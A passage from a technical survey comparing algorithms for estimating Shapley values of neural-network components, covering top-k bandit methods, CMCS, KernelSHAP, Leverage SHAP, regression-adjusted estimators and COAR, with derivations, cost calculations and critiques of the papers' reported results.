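| Face classifier's accuracy on PPB, originally 84.9% | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the original attack, and accuracy left on unaltered images | 16, 67% | 20, 53.2% |

These tests favour Neuron Shapley somewhat, because they remove filters and measure the same score that its values divide among the filters. They are also the relevant tests for someone who intends to remove filters. Conductance used only 100 images to rank Inception-v3's filters, fewer than the number of classes, and a reviewer called this unfair. Doubling the number of images to 200 only reduced the removals needed from 59 to 57.

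The claim that both methods need nearly the same amount of computation is much weaker. The paper's count of 45 million forward passes is ten times the 4.5 million evaluations that 3,000 truncated walks can make. The decimal point may be misplaced, or the run may have had 30,000 walks, which would give 45 million evaluations but still not satisfy the stopping rule.

The smaller count fits the running time better. In 21 hours, 100 machines provide 7.6 million machine-seconds, which allows 1.7 seconds per evaluation for 4.5 million evaluations, but only 0.17 seconds for 45 million. To finish an evaluation in 0.17 seconds, a machine with 12 processor cores would have to classify about 760 images per second, which seems too fast for a network of this size.

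The figure for conductance, 46 million gradient computations, reflects a slow way of calculating it. Ghorbani and Zou computed each filter's conductance separately. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had already proved that this is unnecessary. Conductance equals the sum, over small steps from the baseline to the image, of the output's gradient with respect to the neuron multiplied by the change in the neuron's activation:

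$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\partial F(x^{(j)})}{\partial y}\left(y(x^{(j)})-y(x^{(j-1)})\right)$$

Here $F$ is the output, $y$ is the neuron's activation and $x^{(j)}$ is the input after $j$ of $J$ steps. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron, so with 100 images and 50 steps, conductance for all the filters takes about 5,000 gradient computations. Even if each one takes as much compute as three forward passes, the total is equivalent to about 15,000 passes, nearly 40,000 times fewer than the search's 576 million image passes.

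Neuron Shapley's better results took far more computation, so conductance remains a reasonable first choice when a rough ranking is enough. However, conductance needs a score with a usable gradient, while the bandit search works with any computable score, including accuracy.

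## Later algorithms for finding the top k components

Neuron Shapley's search measures every active filter that a permutation walk reaches. Later algorithms are more selective about which components they sample next, and some also draw coalitions in a way that makes two components easier to compare. Their original tests used small games, mostly with a model's input features as players.

### Measuring the error of a top-k answer

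Let $\phi_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th largest Shapley value. The inclusion-exclusion error of a chosen set of $k$ components is the smallest $\varepsilon\ge0$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\phi_i\ge\phi_{(k)}-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every chosen } i,\qquad \phi_j\le\phi_{(k)}+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every excluded } j$$

The inclusion condition limits how low a chosen component's value can be, and the exclusion condition limits how high a missed component's value can be. In the small game, E has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the redundant components A and B have 1/4 each. With $k=2$, the sets {E, A} and {E, B} both have an error of zero, because A and B are tied. The set {A, B} satisfies the inclusion condition with $\varepsilon=0$ but misses E, so its error is 1/4. The 2023 preprint of *SHAP@k* used only the inclusion condition, which would count {A, B} as a perfect answer. The published version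 (2024) added the exclusion condition.

An algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if its error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Kolpaczki and colleagues also use a simpler measure, the share of the $k$ chosen components that belong in the top $k$. If many components ranked near $k$ have almost the same value, this share can be low even when the error is tiny.

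### Choosing the next component to sample

*Identifying Top-k Players in Cooperative Games via Shapley Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) proposed Border Uncertainty Sampling. The border is the midpoint between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th largest estimates. For each component, the algorithm multiplies the distance between its estimate and the border by its number of samples, then samples the component with the smallest product. It would therefore sample a component 0.1 from the border after 4 samples, with a product of 0.4, before one 0.01 away after 50 samples, with a product of 0.5.

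In the long run, the products even out, so a component half as far from the border gets about twice as many samples. But it needs four times as many to be placed on the correct side with the same confidence, so the rule undersamples the components closest to the border. The rule can also get stuck on an inert component. If the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th estimates are both zero, an inert component's product is always zero, and the rule may keep choosing it unless ties are broken at random.

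Each sample takes two evaluations. The method has no guarantee, but a researcher can stop it at any time. In simulations with up to 100 players and normally distributed contributions, it found more of the top 10 than uniform sampling and two existing bandit algorithms did. Its lead was smaller in games built from groups of players who score only together. One of those tests used a budget of up to 2,000 for a 10-player game, which has only 1,024 coalitions.

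After a warm-up, SHAP@K samples two components at a time. It splits the components into the $k$ with the highest estimates and the rest, then picks the component with the lowest lower confidence bound in the first group and the one with the highest upper bound in the second. It samples both, updates their intervals and repeats until the chosen pair's intervals overlap by at most $\varepsilon$. In the earlier example with four filters and $k=2$, it would choose filter 2, whose interval starts at 0.020, and filter 3, whose interval ends at 0.032. The procedure comes from LUCB, an existing bandit algorithm.

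The preprint compared SHAP@K with sampling until every interval was at most $\varepsilon$ wide, using small neural networks that assess loan applications. With $k=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the latter needed 3.3 to 14.2 times as many evaluations as SHAP@K. On the dataset with the most features (61), SHAP@K took about 28,000 evaluations instead of 398,000. On the dataset with the fewest (11), it took about 3,200 instead of 10,500, which is still more than the 2,048 needed to compute the values exactly.

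SHAP@K replaces LUCB's Hoeffding intervals with normal ones and divides $\delta$ among the components, but its guarantee is weaker than it appears because it doesn't correct for checking the intervals after every round. Normal intervals can also miss rare contributions. The head in the earlier example, which contributes in only one order out of a hundred, has a 74% chance of contributing nothing in a warm-up of 30 samples, in which case the search is unlikely to sample it again.

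### Why ranking depends on differences

Suppose $\phi_i>\phi_j$ and a method measures both components once in each of $M$ rounds. For large $M$, the chance that it ranks them in the wrong order is about

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{M}\,\frac{\phi_i-\phi_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right),\qquad \sigma_{ij}^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the two contributions in one round. The mean squared error of the estimates depends only on $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$. Two methods can therefore estimate values equally well and still differ in how well they rank components, because errors that two components share cancel when they are compared.

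Permutation walks are bad at comparing substitutes. The contributions in a walk have a fixed total, so credit for one component leaves less for the others. In the small game, every walk gives 1/2 to exactly one of A and B, so the difference between their contributions is either 1/2 or −1/2, with a variance of 1/4. Measuring A and B in separate random orders would halve the variance to 1/8.

### Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling

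Kolpaczki and colleagues designed Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS) to give components a positive covariance. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a coalition size from 0 to $n$, with each size equally likely, then draw a random coalition $S$ of that size.
2. Evaluate $V(S)$.
3. Flip each component in turn: remove it if it is in $S$, add it if it isn't, and evaluate the result. Restore $S$ before the next flip.
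4. Record each component's contribution as the score with it minus the score without it.

A round yields $n$ contributions from $n+1$ evaluations, the same as a permutation walk. The estimates are unbiased. CMCS measures the step from a coalition $T$ to $T\cup\{i\}$ if it draws either of the two, and the probabilities of these draws add up to the weight of $T$ in the Shapley formula:

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{|T|}}+\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{|T|+1}}=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

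The table shows every possible round in the small game.

| Coalition drawn | Probability | A's contribution | B's contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| E | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A | 1/12 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/12 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| E, A | 1/12 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| E, B | 1/12 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| A, B | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, A, B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

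A's contribution still has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 1/16, so CMCS estimates its value no more precisely than permutation walks do. But the difference between A's and B's contributions is zero two thirds of the time, and its variance is $\frac13\times\frac14=\frac1{12}$, a third of the variance with permutation walks. If B were worth 0.01 less than A and the variances stayed the same, ranking them correctly with 95% probability would take about 2,300 rounds of CMCS or 6,800 permutation walks.

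With $m$ interchangeable components instead of two, CMCS reduces the variance of the difference by a factor of $m+1$, or 11 for ten copies. Reversed pairs of permutations do better than CMCS with two copies but much worse with ten. CMCS has no advantage for comparing E with A, because E's contribution never varies. Kolpaczki and colleagues give a formula for the covariance in any game but only conjecture that it is usually positive.

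With CMCS, the contributions no longer sum to the same total in every round, and the total is correct only on average. In the small game, they sum to 3/2 in a round that draws the empty coalition and to 1/2 in a round that draws the full network.

### Skipping components

With 10% of components active, a permutation walk takes 19% of the evaluations of a full walk, while a CMCS round takes about 10%. CMCS computes each contribution from only $V(S)$ and the value after flipping one component, so measuring $a$ components takes $a+1$ evaluations.

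CMCS@K is one of two variants that use this. It starts with full rounds of CMCS, then measures only the two components that SHAP@K would choose. It gets both contributions from three evaluations instead of the four needed to measure them separately.

Greedy CMCS usually measures more than two components per round. For each pair with one component inside the current top $k$ and one outside, it estimates the probability that the two are in the wrong order, using the rounds that measured both. It always selects the pair with the highest estimate, never selects the pair with the lowest, and selects the others with probabilities that increase with their estimates. The printed pseudocode uses the sum of the observed differences where the formula uses their mean, which would make every comparison look far more certain than it is.

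### Results on games of 10 to 20 players

Kolpaczki and colleagues tested these methods on ten games small enough to solve exactly. In seven, the players were the input features of a dataset, and the score of a subset of features was the performance of a random forest trained on only that subset. The other three explained a single prediction of a trained model, such as an image classifier or a language model that rates film reviews.

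The two best methods were KernelSHAP, a regression method, and Stratified SVARM, which averages the scores of coalitions instead of marginal contributions. They led on both mean squared error and inclusion-exclusion (top-k) error, but in a different order. CMCS was clearly behind them on mean squared error and almost level on top-k error. Comparing CMCS with permutation sampling is more informative, because both methods get about one marginal contribution per evaluation with the same variance. Their mean squared errors were nearly equal, as the theory predicts, but CMCS had a much lower top-k error, which is good evidence that the covariance matters.

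Kolpaczki and colleagues started from independent samples, then gave all components coalitions of the same size, then the same coalition, and finally reused that coalition's score. Each step reduced the error, but reusing the score reduced it most, so covariance was not the largest source of improvement. Selective sampling then halved the error at larger budgets.

They also counted the evaluations each method needed to meet the SHAP@K stopping rule for a PAC answer, with $k=5$, $\varepsilon=0.0005$ and $\delta=0.01$. The table gives averages over 200 runs for six of the ten games.

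| Game | Players | Coalitions | SHAP@K | CMCS@K | Greedy CMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10 | 1,024 | 3,723 | 2,976 | 4,593 |
| Wine | 13 | 8,192 | 34,953 | 29,913 | 34,265 |
| Film-review sentiment | 14 | 16,384 | 626,346 | 568,261 | 447,252 |
| ImageNet | 14 | 16,384 | 135,851 | 108,267 | 261,586 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 65,536 | 15,124 | 12,000 | 16,260 |
| German credit | 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,939 | 16,437 | 22,327 |

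CMCS@K took the fewest evaluations of the value function in nine of the ten games, but in six of the ten it took more than an exact calculation would need. In the sentiment game it averaged about 568,000 evaluations, 35 times the number of coalitions, so most of them must have repeated earlier ones. That average is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 157,000, because some predictions were much harder than others. Sampling was worthwhile in the larger games, such as German credit, where CMCS@K took about 16,000 evaluations, 64 times fewer than an exact calculation.

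CMCS@K needed 9% to 25% fewer evaluations than SHAP@K. Reusing $V(S)$ would save 25% on its own, so the positive covariance seems to have saved no further evaluations. This is because the stopping rule compares a separate interval for each component and does not account for the covariance between their errors. A rule based on intervals for the differences between components could stop earlier. For A and B in the small game, it would need about a third as many rounds.

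### Networks with thousands of components

None of these papers reports a test on thousands of components. The comparison with exact calculation cannot be repeated for 144 components, because no one can evaluate all $2^{144}$ coalitions. The computation needed to find the top $k$ depends on the number of components, the noise in their contributions and how close their values are to the value at rank $k$.

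CMCS@K took about 820 evaluations per player on German credit and about 41,000 on the sentiment game. At these rates, 144 heads would need roughly 118,000 to 5.8 million evaluations, or 61 million to 3 billion forward passes if each evaluation uses 512 examples. The true figure could be lower if most heads are clearly irrelevant, or higher if many have values close to the top-k border.

The tolerance matters even more. Suppose two of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters have equal values at the border, and their contributions have a standard deviation of 0.009, as in the earlier example of a filter that changes 1% of answers. With $\delta=0.05$ divided among all the filters, SHAP@K's rule would need about 710,000 samples of each one to reach Neuron Shapley's tolerance of 0.0001, but about 7,100 to reach a tolerance of 0.001.

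Inception-v3 also fails after losing about a tenth of its filters, so only about three of the 30 coalitions in a standard warm-up would leave a working network. CMCS could evaluate $S$ first and skip the flips if accuracy is below a floor. About nine in ten rounds would then need only one evaluation, but the estimates would have the same bias as with any other accuracy floor.

Running the search on many machines is harder. CMCS@K chooses which components to measure next after every three evaluations, so there is little work to divide among the 100 machines that Ghorbani and Zou used. Greedy CMCS can measure more components per round, but for Inception-v3 it would have to track about 148 million pairs of filters.

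### Normal intervals in a 2026 continual-learning method

The Shapley Neuron Valuation method of Vahedifar and colleagues runs on thousands of filters and keeps Neuron Shapley's combination of permutation walks, truncation and an active set. It is designed for continual learning, which means training a network on a series of tasks without losing performance on the earlier ones. After each task, the method finds the most valuable 10% or 20% of the filters in ResNet-18 and freezes their weights so that later training can't overwrite them.

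The algorithm keeps sampling a filter while its estimate is within $z\,s_i/\sqrt{t_i}$ of the $k$-th largest estimate, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the filter's $t_i$ samples and $z$ is the normal critical value for 95% confidence. These confidence intervals omit the Bernstein bound's range term, which shortens the search but removes protection against rare large contributions. They also do not correct for the number of filters or for repeated checks.

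The printed algorithm also lacks a minimum number of samples and a tolerance. If the variance of a single sample counts as zero, every interval has zero width after the first walk, and the search ends there. Once the variances are positive, the search can't end, because without a tolerance the $k$-th filter always stays active. A warm-up like SHAP@K's and a tolerance like Neuron Shapley's would fix both faults.

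Vahedifar and colleagues measured what each shortcut did on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, divided into ten tasks:

| Method | Valuation time per task | Final accuracy | Standard deviation of scores between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 5.2 minutes | 54.92% | 0.008 |
| With truncation | 2.6 minutes | 54.84% | 0.012 |
| With truncation and active set | 1.3 minutes | 54.70% | 0.018 |

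They conclude that the fourfold speedup sacrifices very little, and the loss of 0.22 points of accuracy is small. But plain sampling with a quarter of the samples would also take about a quarter of the time, and its standard deviation would double to 0.016, still slightly below the full method's 0.018. The table therefore doesn't show that the shortcuts are better than taking fewer samples. They might still be, because an active set should concentrate precision near the border, which a standard deviation over all filters would not show.

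The final accuracy is also an indirect test of the ranking, because a network can learn well even when some of the frozen filters are the wrong ones. On ImageNet divided into ten tasks, the method reached 41.30%, compared with 38.42% for the next-best method that stores no old examples. The paper's comparison of computational requirements gives the method 39.42% in what appears to be the same experiment, which would reduce its lead from 2.88 points to 1. Vahedifar and colleagues name the computation needed for the valuation step as the method's main practical limitation and expect it to grow with the network's width.

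## Fitting Shapley values by regression and reusing evaluations

Permutation walks and CMCS get about one marginal contribution from each evaluation, so a single evaluation improves the estimates of only one or two components. Regression methods fit a simple formula to the scores of many coalitions instead of measuring marginal contributions, and every score affects the estimates of all $n$ components.

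### Shapley values as a least-squares fit

The formula predicts a coalition's score by starting from $V(\emptyset)$ and adding one number $\beta_i$ for each member. No real network follows it exactly, because components interact. But with the right weights on the coalitions, the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values. The fit minimizes

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}\mu(|S|)\Big(V(S)-V(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

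subject to the constraint $\sum_i\beta_i=V(N)-V(\emptyset)$. Charnes, Golany and colleagues published this connection in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee built the KernelSHAP method on it in 2017.

A short proof comes from Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. Let $w(s)=\mu(s)/(n-1)$, which doesn't change the solution. For any two components, the coalitions that contain one but not the other have a total weight of exactly $1/n$. This makes the equations for the minimum easy to solve, and the solution is

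$$\beta_i=\frac{V(N)-V(\emptyset)}{n}+\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(|S|)\big(n\,\mathbb{1}[i\in S]-|S|\big)V(S)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i\in S]$ is 1 if $i$ belongs to $S$ and 0 otherwise. A coalition of size $s$ that contains $i$ therefore has the coefficient $(n-s)w(s)=1/\left(n\binom{n-1}{s-1}\right)$. One that lacks $i$ has $-s\,w(s)=-1/\left(n\binom{n-1}{s}\right)$. These are the weights of $V(S)$ in the Shapley formula, so $\beta_i=\phi_i$.

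In the small game with E and the redundant pair A and B, all six partial coalitions have the same weight. After substituting the constraint, the sum of squared errors is proportional to

$$2\left(\beta_E-\tfrac12\right)^2+\beta_A^2+\left(\beta_A-\tfrac12\right)^2+\beta_B^2+\left(\beta_B-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The minimum is at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which are the Shapley values. The formula still misses the scores of four coalitions by 1/4 each, because a sum of separate contributions cannot describe two components that can replace each other.

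### KernelSHAP's bias and variance

The full fit needs the scores of all $2^n$ coalitions. KernelSHAP evaluates the full and empty networks, draws $L$ other coalitions with probability proportional to $\mu$, and fits the formula to those. The sampling already accounts for the weights, so the sampled fit is an ordinary least-squares problem with a constraint.

The constraint gives one equation, so determining the $n$ numbers requires at least $n-1$ sampled coalitions. The $n-1$ partial coalitions of a single permutation walk are enough, and fitting the formula to them returns the walk's marginal contributions.

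Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, examined whether the sampled fit is biased. The fit's solution multiplies the inverse of a random matrix, which records how often components appear together, by a random vector that depends on the scores. The average of this product has no simple formula, so they could prove only that KernelSHAP converges to the Shapley values as $L$ grows.

KernelSHAP also has a provably unbiased version, which calculates the regression's expected matrix exactly from the sampling probabilities and estimates only the vector. However, this version doesn't correct for chance imbalances in the sample. For example, a component that should appear in half of the coalitions might appear in 53% of them. KernelSHAP adjusts for this excess because it computes the matrix from the sampled coalitions. If a network followed the additive formula perfectly, KernelSHAP would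 give exact values once there were enough samples to determine the fit, while the unbiased version would still be noisy.

Covert and Lee treated a model's input features as the players in their experiments. They explained 100 predictions on each of three datasets, repeating every estimate 100 times with 256 samples. KernelSHAP's variance, summed over features, was between 0.0002 and 0.0007, and its squared bias rounded to zero at four decimal places. The unbiased version's variance was between 0.0125 and 0.2561. Its measured squared bias reached 0.0026, which is what 100 runs with a variance of 0.2561 would produce by chance.

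The next table gives the number of samples each method needed to reach the same mean squared error, relative to the best method on each dataset. The breast cancer model used 100 genes as its features.

| Method | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
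| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing a negligible bias therefore took at least 24 times as many samples. This is strong evidence for using the original version, at least when the additive formula fits reasonably well.

KernelSHAP has no simple formula for its standard error. Covert and Lee estimate it by splitting the sample into batches, computing Shapley values separately from each batch and measuring their spread. They assume that the variance falls in proportion to $1/L$, which held in their tests. Each batch must contain enough coalitions to determine the fit, which means more than 17,000 for Inception-v3's 17,216 filters.

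They also adapted the method to scores that average over a dataset, by evaluating each sampled coalition on one random example. Estimators that evaluated every coalition on the whole dataset were too slow to run to convergence, which agrees with the earlier calculation for permutation walks.

### Paired coalitions

The paired methods in the table evaluate each sampled coalition $S$ together with its complement $N\setminus S$, which contains all the other components. Under the constraint, the two squared errors depend on the $\beta_i$ only through the difference between the two scores. The paired fit therefore solves

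$$\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\approx\frac{V(S)-V(N\setminus S)+V(N)-V(\emptyset)}{2}$$

For the coalition of A alone in the small game, the right-hand side is $(1/2-1+1)/2=1/4$, A's exact value. The coalition of E alone gives 1/2, and the constraint then gives B's value. The equations also give exact values in any game whose components interact only in pairs, because the interaction terms in the difference reduce to a sum of separate contributions.

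Reversed permutations have the same property for the same reason. Walking a permutation in reverse order passes through the complements of the first walk's coalitions, so the two walks together form $n-1$ complementary pairs.

Pairing also wastes evaluations when $V(S)+V(N\setminus S)$ is the same for every $S$, because the complement's score then follows from the score of $S$. This happens in the earlier game, where a network works if at least two of its three components are intact.

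Covert and Lee report that pairing made KernelSHAP nine times faster on average, but only 2.5 times faster on the breast cancer data, the game closest in size to a transformer's 144 heads. In their pseudocode, a pair counts as one sample even though it takes two evaluations. If the same is true in their results table, the speedups measured in evaluations are half as large.

### Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter changed how KernelSHAP chooses its coalitions. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions most often, on the intuition that terms with a high weight matter most. Musco and Witter instead follow regression theory and draw each coalition in proportion to its leverage, which measures how much the fit depends on that coalition. Computing leverage for $2^n-2$ coalitions would normally be infeasible, but they proved that a coalition of size $s$ has leverage $1/\binom{n}{s}$. Their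 method, Leverage SHAP, therefore draws a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. It also evaluates each coalition's complement, and it weights the coalitions in the fit to correct for the changed probabilities.

Their theorem states that about

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

evaluations, multiplied by an unspecified constant, are enough to bring the weighted squared error of the fit within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this grows only slightly faster than $n$.

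The theorem bounds how well the estimates predict coalition scores, not how close they are to the Shapley values. A corollary converts one into the other:

$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weighted squared error of the best fit divided by the weighted squared size of the part it explains, after subtracting an equal share of the total from every component. A network close to additive has a small $\gamma$. In the small game $\gamma$ is 3, but adding 141 inert heads lowers it to 0.34. Musco and Witter found median values of $\gamma$ between 0.14 and 0.40 on four datasets with 4 to 12 features. Calculating $\gamma$ exactly requires every coalition's score, which is infeasible for a large network.

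The corollary also bounds only the total squared error, and nearly all of that error could be in one component. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% multiplies the second term of the evaluation count by five, but would barely change the number of walks under Hoeffding's inequality.

Musco and Witter tested the methods on models built from decision trees, for which they could compute the exact Shapley values. The next table shows the mean squared error relative to the squared size of the true values on their largest dataset, which has about 100 features describing US communities. Each method used $10n$ evaluations.

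| Method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.118 |
| Uniform sizes, without pairing | 0.067 |
| Permutation sampling (SHAP software library) | 0.029 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.026 |
| KernelSHAP, optimized (SHAP software library) | 0.023 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.014 |

Pairing accounts for more of the improvement than the choice of subset sizes does. Leverage SHAP's relative error of 0.014 corresponds to a typical error of about 12% of the size of the values. Its error was half that of the optimized KernelSHAP on average across all datasets and budgets, but only about 35% lower on the four datasets with the most features. Each path through the trees in these experiments tests at most four features, which limits how many features can interact. Attention heads may interact in larger groups, and pairing helps less with larger groups.

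Musco and Witter report that in 2025 Chen, Seshadri and colleagues proved a guarantee for KernelSHAP as well, in a framework that covers both methods.

### How regression distributes the error

Comparing regression with permutation sampling shows the effect of reusing evaluations. In this example there are 144 heads, and all except the components E, A and B are inert. The typical errors below come from the standard large-sample formula for the variance of a regression. They are for 14,300 evaluations, the number in 100 walks when the scores of the full and empty networks are reused. Neither method uses pairing, which would make both exact in this game.

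| | Permutation walks | Regression, uniform sizes |
|---|---|---|
| A or B (true value 0.25) | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| E (true value 0.5) | 0 | 0.003 |
| An inert head | 0 | 0.003 |
| Square root of the total squared error | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Permutation sampling and regression have the same total squared error, but permutation sampling concentrates it on the redundant pair, while regression spreads it over every head. Regression is better for estimating the value of a redundant head, but it gives inert heads small nonzero values that could be mistaken for real effects. Drawing coalition sizes as KernelSHAP does would increase the total squared error by about 87%.

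Regression can have a higher total squared error than permutation sampling. With ten interchangeable heads instead of two, the same formula gives regression 2.1 times the total squared error of permutation sampling, because the additive fit is worse for a larger group of interchangeable heads.

### Averaging scores instead of contributions

It's also possible to reuse evaluations without fitting anything. The Shapley formula splits into two averages:

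$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\bar V_i^{+}(s)-\frac1n\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\bar V_i^{-}(s)$$

Here $\bar V_i^{+}(s)$ is the mean score of the coalitions of size $s$ that contain $i$, and $\bar V_i^{-}(s)$ is the mean for those that don't. Every coalition either contains a component or lacks it, so each score contributes to one of the two averages for every component. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) calls the simplest version of this method maximum sample reuse. This version reweights the scores of randomly drawn coalitions to estimate both averages without bias.

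The weakness of maximum sample reuse is that its variance depends on the size of the scores instead of the differences between them. Suppose a model has 144 heads and every coalition of them has an accuracy of 0.5, so all the Shapley values are zero. Permutation sampling and regression would return exactly zero. Maximum sample reuse with uniform sizes and 14,300 evaluations would have a typical error of 0.014 per head, more than twice the average head's value in XLM-R, because a head may appear more often than expected in the sampled coalitions of some sizes.

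Stratified SVARM (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) removes this error by estimating each $\bar V_i^{+}(s)$ and $\bar V_i^{-}(s)$ separately. In the example, every mean would be 0.5 and every estimate zero. Each evaluation updates one mean for each of the $n$ components. For 144 heads, it takes at least 1,460 evaluations to give every mean at least one score. That is about as many as ten walks use, and far fewer than stratified sampling of marginal contributions needs.

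Witter and colleagues reduce the variance by combining the averages with a regression. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a function $f$ to the scores of some sampled coalitions, choosing a type of function whose Shapley values are easy to compute.
2. Compute the exact Shapley values of $f$.
3. Use maximum sample reuse to estimate the Shapley values of the remainder, $V-f$, and add them to those of $f$.

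The two parts sum to the right answer by the additivity axiom. The variance depends on how far $f$ is from $V$, so a closer fit makes the correction more precise. A poor fit adds no bias as long as the fit and the correction use different coalitions. Witter and colleagues ensure this by cross-fitting. They divide the sample into parts, compute the correction on each part using a function fitted to the others, and average the results.

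If $f$ is additive and both steps use the same coalitions, the correction is always zero and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP. The cross-fitted additive version had about the same error as Leverage SHAP in their tests, so it removes the bias without the large increase in variance that Covert and Lee found.

The function can also be a set of decision trees, which can represent interactions. On eight datasets, Witter and colleagues' methods had up to 11 times lower error than permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP. But the trees need enough data, and with few evaluations they did worse than KernelSHAP. A related method, ProxySPEX, also fits trees but doesn't correct their errors. Witter and colleagues report that ProxySPEX does better than KernelSHAP with up to $5n$ evaluations and worse with larger budgets.

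### Regression on whole networks

For XLM-R's 144 heads, $10n$ evaluations come to 1,440. With 512 examples per evaluation, that is about 737,000 forward passes, the same amount of computation as ten permutation walks. Solving the regression takes a fraction of a second.

A regression over the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 is still manageable, since its matrix has $17{,}216^2\approx296$ million entries, which take about 2.4 GB at eight bytes each. But determining the fit requires at least 17,215 partial coalitions, and $10n$ evaluations with 128 images each would take 22 million forward passes.

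The greater difficulty is that Inception-v3 stops working once about 10% of its filters are missing, as the removal curves showed. If the coalition size is uniform, only one coalition in ten has at least 90% of its filters intact. Under KernelSHAP, a size $s$ has probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s(n-s)}=\frac1n\left(\frac1s+\frac1{n-s}\right)$$

Without the factor $1/n$, the sum over all sizes is $2\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{17{,}215}\right)\approx20.66$. For sizes of at least $0.9n$, the $1/s$ terms add up to about $\ln(1/0.9)\approx0.11$, and the $1/(n-s)$ terms add up to $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{1{,}721}\approx8.03$. The share of working coalitions is therefore $8.13/20.66\approx39\%$.

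Another 39% keep at most a tenth of their filters, so pairing matches almost every working network with one that doesn't work. About 14% of all draws remove ten filters or fewer, which would usually change accuracy by less than the noise in a batch of 128 images. The 39% therefore overstates KernelSHAP's advantage.

Dead networks also make the additive formula fit badly. It predicts that a coalition with 80% of the filters has about 80% of the full network's accuracy, but the true figure is near zero. Suppose accuracy depends only on the number of intact filters, and rises in a straight line from 0 to 74% as the last tenth of them is added. Each filter's Shapley value is then 0.00004. After 4.5 million evaluations, about the number in Ghorbani and Zou's search, regression with uniform coalition sizes would have a typical error of 0.0005 per filter, 11 times the Shapley value. Pairing reduces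 this to 0.0003. Complete permutation walks would have an error of 0.000008, because they compare networks that differ by a single filter.

Witter and colleagues' approach suggests a remedy. Let $g(s)$ be the average accuracy of coalitions of size $s$, which a removal curve estimates. Because $g$ depends only on coalition size, every component has the same Shapley value under it, $(g(n)-g(0))/n$. A researcher can subtract $g(s)$ from the score of each coalition of size $s$, run the regression on the remainders, and add this common value back to each estimate. In the idealized network, the remainders would all be zero and the error would vanish. In a real network, they would show how much it matters which filters are missing. How much this would help in practice is untested.

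If coalition sizes are drawn uniformly, assigning $V(\emptyset)$ to every coalition with less than 90% of the units, without evaluating it, would save nine tenths of the evaluations. This resembles an accuracy floor, but the regression constraint still forces the estimates to add up to the full total. If the skipped networks still have some accuracy, ignoring it changes how the credit is divided but leaves none of it unassigned.

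### COAR and small ablations

COAR, the method of Shah and colleagues, avoids dead networks by ablating only a small, fixed share of the components at a time. It zeroes the weights of random sets of that size, records the network's output on an example, and uses ordinary least squares to fit an additive formula with separate coefficients for each example. The image classifiers in the main experiments were larger than most networks in the Shapley literature.

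| Network | Components | Share ablated | Evaluations | Evaluations per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 82,944 weight-matrix rows | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

Shah and colleagues tested whether the coefficients predict the effect of new random ablations. For ResNet-50, predictions and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.65, which means the formula explains about 42% of the variation in output between ablations. The best alternative, which ablates each component alone, had a correlation of 0.34. For ResNet-18 the correlation was 0.74, falling to 0.68 when the test ablated 15% of filters instead of 10%. The additive formula is therefore a useful but far from complete description of the network's behavior near its intact state.

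COAR's coefficients are not Shapley values, because they come from coalitions of a single size. Like truncated walks, they undervalue redundant components. In a large network, only about 5% of the sets that remove A also remove B, so A's coefficient would be about a twentieth of E's, whereas its Shapley value is half of E's. Ablating more components would produce more coalitions in which both A and B are missing, but the network might then stop working.

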